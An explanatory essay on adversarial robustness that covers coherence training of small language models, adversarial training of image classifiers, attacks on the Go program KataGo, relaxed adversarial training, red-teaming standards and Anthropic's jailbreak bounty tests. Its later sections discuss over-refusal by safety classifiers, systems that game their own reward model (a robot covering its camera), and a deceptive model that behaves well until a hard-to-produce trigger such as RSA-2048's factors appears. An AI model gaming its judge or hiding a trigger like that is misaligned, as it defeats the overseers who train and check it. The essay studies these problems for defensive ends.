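Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured the exploitability of four small models and planned to abandon the project if every median was below 0.05. They all were, with the highest at 0.024. Dragonevskiy then found that the remaining exploitability was concentrated in areas such as negations and claims that the models judged differently in Russian and English. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median exploitability was 0.43 for claims about mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. The maximum for a pair of prices is 0.5, which a model reaches if it is certain of both a claim and its negation.

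Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on factual questions, while penalising it for the largest profit that a trader limited to two propositions could guarantee. For a claim and its negation, this profit is half the amount by which the sum of their probabilities differs from 1. A later experiment added a term that rewards accurate probabilities on propositions whose truth is known. In the table, reasoning questions require the model to chain comparisons.

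| Training | Median negation exploitability | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: facts and trader | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, trader and accuracy term | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but no less exploitable. Adding the trader in the first experiment nearly eliminated exploitability on negations. However, two of the four runs became coherent by sacrificing accuracy, and their answers to the reasoning questions were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. In the other, its answers were extreme and agreed with each other but bore little relation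 to the truth. The trader's profit is zero in both cases, so the penalty doesn't discourage either.

The accuracy term largely fixed the problem, and eight of the ten runs in the second experiment met the standard for stability. However, Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the trader's penalty and began selecting, during each run, the version with the best combined score for accuracy and coherence. Four more runs with the original weight also avoided the collapse, so the lower weight wasn't essential, but selecting versions may still have helped.

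The accuracy term by itself reduced negation exploitability from 0.282 to 0.118, which isn't surprising, because it teaches the model the right answer for both a claim and its negation. It didn't reduce inconsistencies between question formats, but adding the trader did. The trader's average profit from these inconsistencies was 0.116 after training on facts alone, 0.137 with the accuracy term, and 0.041 with both the term and the trader. In another experiment, a small neural network had to find profitable bets on its own among decoys that could never guarantee a profit. It learned to put about 75% of its budget on the profitable bets, and training against it worked about as well as training against the best possible trader.

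The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters. Negation exploitability fell to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four exploratory runs with adjusted settings did not collapse, but four is too few to show that the problem is solved.

A low exploitability score at this size can also be misleading even when the model has not been trained against a trader. Dragonevskiy rated the confidence of each answer from 0 for a probability of 0.5 to 1 for complete certainty. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored close to 1 on most items, although many of them concerned invented people and objects it could know nothing about. The trader cannot exploit a model that is certain of a claim and equally certain that its negation is false, whether or not the claim is true. Part of Qwen2.5's apparent coherence was therefore unfounded confidence. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter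 model from a different family, had a higher median exploitability but was much more confident about real things than invented ones.

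## Adversarial training: models fitted against a chosen attacker

Dragonevskiy's method trains a model against the most profitable trader in a small class. Researchers had already used the same approach, called adversarial training, on image classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "cat" or "truck" to pictures. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier give the wrong label.

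### Minimising the worst loss

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's parameters. The attacker adds a change δ from the set S of allowed changes. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each picture, the attacker picks the change that makes the loss largest. The designer picks the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything.

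The set S defines the adversary class. A common choice lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, which leaves the picture looking much the same to a person. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attacker who stays within S can fool the network, even with a method nobody has thought of yet.

Finding the worst change is the difficult part. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so nobody can try every combination of changes. Mądry and colleagues use the gradient of the loss instead, which shows for each of these numbers whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Their training loop works as follows:

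1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and move each one to a random point within its allowed set.
2. Calculate the gradient, and move every number in the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any number has moved further than S allows, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, then start again with a new batch.

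This search could miss the worst change. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses for each picture were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and compared this class of attackers to the polynomial-time adversaries of cryptography. The comparison is loose because they had no proof that fooling the network requires solving a hard problem, only evidence that one search method kept reaching similar results.

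Their best networks still labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the figure was 46%.

### The worst attack on a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the worst change has an exact formula. The classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct answer y, so a positive margin means the classifier is right.

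Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. Moving xᵢ by the full e in the harmful direction lowers the margin by e|wᵢ|. The attacker can do this to every input at once, so the worst margin is

y(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) − e(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an e of 0.1, the margin falls by 0.35. Small changes lower the margin much more when there are many inputs. A picture of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and e is 0.25, the margin falls by 9.8. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary pictures and 99% when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.25, where 1 is the difference between black and white.

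Adversarial training is also exact in this case, because the designer can put the worst margin directly into the usual loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)). This discourages large weights, much as adding a penalty on their total size would. But a deduction from the margin raises the loss less as the classifier becomes more confident. At a margin of 10, a deduction of 2 raises the loss by only about 0.0003, whereas a penalty of 2 added to the loss raises it by 2 at any margin.

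### Robustness to a different set of changes

A classifier that resists one set of changes can fail against another. Suppose each input consists of 100 numbers. Classifier A gives the first number a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, while classifier B gives every number a weight of 0.1. Both have a margin of 0.5 on some input.

| What the attacker may change | A's worst margin | B's worst margin |
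|---|---|---|
| Every number, by up to 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Any one number, by up to 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

Each classifier withstands one of these attackers and fails against the other. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues that found similar trade-offs between limits on pixel changes, and between pixel changes and spatial changes such as rotation. Real attackers don't have to respect any of these limits, and might rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object it shows.

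### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy adversarially trained classifiers lose on unaltered images. It covers 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same set of four attacks. The last column covers only the 90 models that could be compared with an ordinarily trained model of exactly the same architecture.

| Pictures and allowed change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost to robust training |
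|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel took the accuracy of ordinary models from published sources, so differences in training data and methods may account for part of these gaps. The loss of accuracy also varies a lot between models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the per-pixel limit reached 93.6% without an attack, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, and 75.3% under attack.

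Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. FAR.AI cites a 2019 proof by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simplified setting. Suppose the correct answer is always +1 or −1, and one input matches it 95% of the time. Each of 100 other inputs equals 0.2 times the correct answer plus independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the 100 weak inputs is right 97.7% of the time, but if an attacker can move every input by 0.4, its accuracy drops to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the reliable input stays at 95%, because a move of 0.4 can't change that input's sign. The weak inputs are real evidence, so a classifier that ignores them to resist attack makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking.

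Training against a stronger attacker can improve robustness only slightly while reducing accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports the effect of letting the attacker change pixels by up to 10/255 during part of a CIFAR-10 model's training. Accuracy under a standard attack rose from 50.7% to 51.1%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.1% to 78.8%.

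### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Many other defences for image classifiers looked strong only because their designers tested them weakly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken defences published at leading conferences. A fixed attack is chosen without regard to the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker designs the attack after learning what the defence is.

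For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is usually zero and an attack that follows it fails. The defence will pass a test with that attack, but pictures that fool the classifier still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by using the gradient of the network that receives the rounded picture.

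Even an attack that learns from its target may need separate tuning for each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found little overlap between the settings that made learned attacks most damaging to different defended agents. A tester who reuses the settings that worked on the last agent will probably overestimate how robust the next one is.

The same has happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in the papers that introduced them.

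### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. Robustness looks easier to achieve in Go than in image classification. Go is zero-sum, so resisting opponents is the whole aim, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. The best programs also learn by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, and idealised versions of this process converge to an unexploitable strategy.

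Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and used the network's output to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It started by playing randomly against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

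The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules in use gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stray stones. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

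They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a very different adversary. It leads KataGo to form a large group of stones in a loop, then captures the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. Go programmers measure this search in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

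| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is close to the maximum at ordinary search levels even though KataGo's average play is superhuman.

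Another measure of a program's robustness is how much computing it takes to train an opponent that beats it. By that measure KataGo was fairly robust, since training the adversary took the equivalent of over 2,000 days on one graphics processor. But that computing was needed only to discover the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

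*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found the same separation of skill from exploitability in Legends of Code and Magic, a digital card game. Agents that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The experiment used only one training run per agent, so the exact gap may not be reliable.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

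KataGo's developers began adversarial training in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the loop trick was under way. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still used a loop but carried out the trick slightly differently.

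In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up by testing three defences. They wanted a program that doesn't make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, forces an attacker to use a lot of computing, and can overcome its weaknesses when given more computing time per move.

One defence was KataGo's own adversarial training, which had continued with more hand-made positions. Another was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

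The remaining defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might evaluate large loops incorrectly. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of top humans.

They then trained fresh adversaries against each defended program.

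| Defended program | Its visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (trick without a loop) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds (last adversary in the series) | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds (adversary trained separately) | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the trick without a loop, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other adversaries in the table used some version of the loop.

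The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The program produced by the arms race also beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, but that what the program learns from one version of the loop doesn't carry over well to the next. A human player would see only minor differences between these versions. Finding the attacks for the arms race took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, which limited how many versions the program could learn from.

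KataGo has since trained on many more examples and now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, its creator says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. But Wu thinks the underlying problem is unsolved. Loops can differ in size, in how much room the stones inside have and in how they interact with neighbouring groups. These features combine in far too many ways to supply examples of them all, whereas people can usually grasp the idea after a few.

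KataGo has also released a transformer-based network, which gives significantly stronger analysis according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable to the loop attack, so there is little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Some AI safety researchers hope to use adversarial training to prevent rare but disastrous behaviour. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a model that does well in training but would behave unacceptably on some input after release. Hubinger uses Paul Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, which permits honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting. A model that does nothing would therefore meet this standard trivially, so the method also has to reward good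 average performance.

Ordinary testing gives only weak protection against rare failures. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in n independent trials, and before the trials every failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next m trials is then m/(n + m + 1). After a million successful trials, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 trials but 50% for the next million. The calculation also assumes that inputs after release resemble those in training, which would be false if the model could distinguish the two and misbehaved only after release.

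An adversary that searches for inputs that trigger bad behaviour could do better than random trials, but some inputs are too hard to produce. Hubinger uses Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains those primes. The adversary can't produce such an input during training without factoring the number, but somebody may publish the factors later. A model's bad behaviour can depend on anything that is easy to check and hard to produce.

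Relaxed adversarial training therefore lets the adversary describe a class of inputs without producing one, for example "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates

P(an input after release fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits).

Training penalises the model according to this estimate. If the overseer thinks that the described inputs have a 1% chance of appearing and that the model would misbehave on half of them, the estimate is 0.5%. Including the chance that the inputs appear keeps the adversary from describing situations that the model will never face.

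The overseer takes on much of the difficulty, because it has to predict what the model would do on inputs that nobody can give it. This probably requires tools for inspecting the model's internals that stay reliable even if the model is trying to deceive the overseer. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is a more capable version of the model, perhaps with human help, so a model that is already deceptive could corrupt its own oversight. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version for this role. The proposal describes conditions under which the method would succeed, but doesn't show that anyone can meet them.

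A more practical approach trains two language models together by reinforcement learning. One learns to write prompts that cause unsafe answers, and the other learns to answer safely and helpfully. Each adapts to the other, so the defender doesn't face a fixed list of attacks. The rewards come from comparing pairs of answers. The game is not zero-sum, because in a purely zero-sum contest over safety the defender could win by refusing every request. This method has produced defenders that were more helpful and harder to attack, along with attackers that can test other models. The Go results are a reason for caution, however, because the program that beat every earlier adversary in its series still lost to one the researchers trained separately.

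### Whether safety requires resistance to adversaries

A public chatbot needs to resist attackers because some users will try to break its rules, so developers have people and programs attack it before release. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system's safety properties must also withstand an adversary when no outsider is attacking.

FAR.AI argues that models often must resist exploitation, because many plans for making AI safe use one model to train or check another. For example, a reward model may score the main system's answers during training, which pushes that system towards whatever scores well, including answers the reward model overrates by mistake. The adversary may be just the training process, with no intention to deceive anyone. FAR.AI considers the risk lower for a system that learns to imitate people, since its training doesn't reward it for fooling a judge. In 2023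 it put the chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world at 20%, and the chance that they never would at 35%. By "solve" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

Critics of this requirement reply that a system trying to defeat its own safeguards is already unsafe, so designers should avoid building one. The usual answer is that a system can find flaws in its goals without trying to. Suppose a cleaning robot scores a room's cleanliness from a camera image and searches for the plan with the highest score. If covering the lens with a picture of a clean room scores higher than cleaning, a thorough enough search will find that plan.

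The critics doubt that capable systems would plan like this. A robot that had learned to clean by cleaning would mostly consider methods that had worked before, and would have no reason to look for images that fool its own judgement. On this view, its idea of cleanliness only has to be right in the situations it meets, not in every situation somebody could construct. Defenders of the requirement respond that new surroundings may expose flaws that never came up in training, and that a search for high scores could then lead the robot to them.

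KataGo's history partly supports both sides. It had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. The flaws did little harm until they trained a program to look for them, which then won almost every game. Safety properties therefore need to be much more robust when something is searching for their flaws. A reward model faces such a search throughout training, while a check that developers run once and don't train on faces much less.

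## Red-teaming standards: resistance to attackers with a stated budget

Nobody has yet built a chatbot that resists every attempt to misuse it, and KataGo's history suggests that training against known attacks won't produce one soon. Developers can aim instead to resist attackers who have limited time, skill and equipment. They test this by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. Testers of safes and computer security products have used such limits for decades, and they specify the attacker much more precisely than most AI rules do.

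### Minutes and tools

A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an attack with tools for 15 minutes. The rating comes from ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005). ULSE is the standards body of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation. UL (2009) lists ten classes of safe, including these four:

| Class | Minutes | What testers may use | Where they attack |
|---|---|---|---|
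| TL-15 | 15 | Tools | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | 30 | Tools and torches | Door and front face |
| TL-30X6 | 30 | Tools | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | 60 | Tools, torches and explosives | Door and body |

According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the test clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take longer. Testers defeat a TL-15 safe if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*.

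The rating therefore specifies the attacker's moves, the time limit and what counts as a loss. A rated safe can still be opened by an attacker outside those limits. A burglar who cuts through the back of a TL-15 safe is outside the adversary class, so the owner should protect the back or buy a safe from an X6 class. Owners can also use the time limit to plan. If guards reach the building within ten minutes of an alarm, a burglar will probably run out of time. The ratings are also used for insurance, and the *Guide to Physical Security* (1980) covers ratings and insurance together.

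### How evaluators score an attack

Time alone is a poor measure of how difficult it is to attack a computer product, because an expert with inside information may need a day where an amateur would need a year. The Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, therefore considers five factors. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points to each, and evaluators add them up to get the attack potential an attacker would need.

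| Factor | Fewest points | In between | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4; up to three months: 10 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
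| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke kinds: 9 |

Suppose an evaluator finds a way to defeat an electronic door lock. The attack takes a proficient person (3 points) three weeks (4). It requires a manual that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3) and several days with the lock (4), but only standard equipment (0). The total is 14 points.

An attack that totals 10 to 13 points requires an attacker of "enhanced-basic" potential. A total of 14 to 19 requires "moderate" potential, 20 to 24 "high", and anything above 24 "beyond high". The attack on the lock therefore requires a moderate attacker. If no attack with a lower total works, the lock resists attackers of enhanced-basic potential.

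In effect, a product's resistance is

min over working attacks a of [ time(a) + expertise(a) + knowledge(a) + access(a) + equipment(a) ].

The attack-potential score, unlike exploitability, fixes the attacker's goal and measures the minimum capability needed to achieve it. One can judge a Go program in a similar way, by how much training an opponent needs to beat it.

The score is less exact than it looks. Common Criteria describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies. Evaluators also often estimate what an attack would require without carrying it out in full. The score leaves out the attacker's motivation because motivation is hard to turn into a probability. The vulnerability analysis also excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms themselves, so a discovery like the attack on HAWK wouldn't change a product's score.

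The largest problem is that attacks get easier after somebody has found them. Suppose the person who defeated the door lock publishes a program that carries out the attack. An amateur can then download it and open the lock within a day, using public information and standard equipment. Only the need for brief access to the lock still adds to the score, which falls from 14 points to 1.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) has evaluators score the discovery of an attack and its use separately, then add the two scores. The two can differ greatly. The loop attack on KataGo took substantial resources to discover, but a Go expert could then use it unaided. The combined score describes what the first attacker needs well, but anyone who learns the attack from someone else needs only the resources to use it.

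### Who the attacker is in AI rules

Rules for AI usually describe the attacker in general terms and let developers decide what counts as passing. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. Their evaluations should match what misusers could realistically get out of the model. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

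NIST, the US standards body, took a similar approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Under the draft, developers describe who might misuse a model and how, then have red teams try to get past the safeguards. Developers again decide how much risk to accept.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, explains how the safeguards are supposed to work, and collects evidence that they do. It then plans how to keep checking them after release, and finally explains why the evidence and the plan are good enough. These steps would make a weak claim easier to spot, but they don't set a number of red-teaming hours or an acceptable failure rate.

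Common practice is still developing. In October 2026, AISI published its view of which technical practices AI developers most urgently need and how it would work with companies to develop them.

Companies' own tests can be much more specific. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack safeguards meant to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about people without expertise who would need a model's help at many steps, so it looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to almost every forbidden question in a field.

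| Test or guidance | Attacker | Resources | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 safe | Burglar at the door or front face | 15 minutes of tool contact | Door shut, no hole of six square inches |
| Common Criteria | Anyone up to a stated attack potential | Points for five factors | No working attack at or below that level |
| EU code | People who would misuse the model | Whatever is realistic for them | The developer's own criteria |
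| NIST draft | People described by the developer | Depends on the description | The developer's own limit |
| AISI's principles | Attackers named by the developer | Depends on the requirements | The developer's argument that its evidence is sufficient |
| Anthropic's private bounty | Mainly non-experts | Two months, up to $15,000 a report | No universal jailbreak |

A pass mark matters only if a developer holds back a model that fails. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announces in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has done this by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that filter dangerous requests and answers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard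 that we believe more capable models require".

This is good evidence that a safeguard standard can delay a product at real cost, but the passage gives no threshold that an outsider could check, and Anthropic both set the standard and judged its own classifiers against it. Amodei proposes legislation that would require testing and auditing. Johnson reports that outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, already work within Anthropic with "employee-like access". On the Common Criteria scale, they would score well above an ordinary user for knowledge of the product, so they can represent a stronger class of attackers.

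### Anthropic's bounty tests in numbers

Sharma and colleagues' system adds two classifiers to a chatbot. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it is produced and can cut it off partway through. To train both, the researchers wrote rules about which content to allow and which to block, then had language models generate examples.

For the private bounty test, the researchers chose 405 people from 800 applicants and asked them to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions. They counted 183 as active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. The testers received a description of the system's design. For most of the programme, they could revise a report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

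To define failure, the researchers collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed the main information in them. A language model then compared each tester's results with this list. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answers did on average. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions.

None of the 113 reports did. Nine succeeded on more than six questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five, and no tester succeeded on more than six across all their reports. The questions varied greatly in difficulty: at the half-detail mark, four reports succeeded on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest. An easier set of questions might therefore have produced a different verdict.

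Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later public test, held in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

| | Private test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
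| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest single reward offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

The two tests involved roughly similar amounts of work but had opposite results. They aren't strictly comparable, since the questions differed and participants in the public test could check their answers with an automatic grader at any time. Still, a few thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the next few thousand won't produce one. The hours are also uncertain, because Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and testers' reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours for the private test.

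Not everyone agrees with this definition of failure. Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect with a simple model, in which an attacker has to complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is

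0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The model suits an amateur who needs help at every step, but not an expert who needs help with only one of the ten. Willison's partial jailbreak may be enough for that expert, so a test that counts only universal jailbreaks could give false reassurance.

The bounty also revealed problems outside the classifiers. One report seemed at first to describe a universal jailbreak, but the attack worked because a programming error let users see a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the classifiers, though they recommend testing the whole system. A real attacker could exploit a fault in any part of it. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the scoring method and probably contained less useful information than their scores suggested.

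In a later version of the test, for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-teamers again worked on eight questions under the half-detail rule, but they also stated how long each attempt had taken to develop. This gives more direct information about the attacker's budget, so the results can include how long a jailbreak took to develop as well as whether one was found.

### Refusing everything

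A chatbot that refuses every request would pass all of these tests. The prototype in the private bounty came uncomfortably close to this, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. A system that refuses this much would be impractical to release.

Sharma and colleagues therefore developed a second version, with more examples of harmless content and new thresholds for blocking. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful refusals below fixed limits. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point in one collection of long conversations. This makes usefulness part of the definition, much as correctness is part of the definition of a cipher.

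In 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with generated jailbreak attempts, they cut the attackers' success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

However, the low refusal rate and the two-month pass come from different systems. The bounty testers attacked the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, and did not get two months to adapt to the second version. An automated set of attempts can't replace the testers, even if it includes new kinds of attack, because it doesn't adapt to the classifiers' responses. Developers should report the attack results and the refusal rate for the same version of a system.

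An average refusal rate also doesn't show which legitimate users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that the second version's wrongful refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A rate that is negligible for the public could still be a nuisance for a chemistry teacher, so refusal tests need to include the legitimate users whose questions most resemble the forbidden ones.

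### What a test without failures shows

Doctors face a similar problem when no patient in a trial has had a particular complication. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons when n is above 30. After 300 operations without a certain complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an occurrence.

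The same calculation works for time. If universal jailbreaks were found at random at a constant rate, 4,720 hours without one would put the rate below 3/4,720 per hour, or about one every 1,600 hours. The private test therefore couldn't rule out a rate of one every 2,000 hours. Finding one in the 3,700 hours of the public test would be unsurprising even if both systems were equally strong.

Three further limits apply even when the trials are random:

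- Somebody has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports none. If a grader recognises only half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- A large test may include few trials of a particular kind. Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 trials, of which 60 are in Welsh. The limit is 0.1% overall but 5% for Welsh.
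- The trials have to be independent. A hundred small variations on one prompt may tell a developer little more than a single prompt would.

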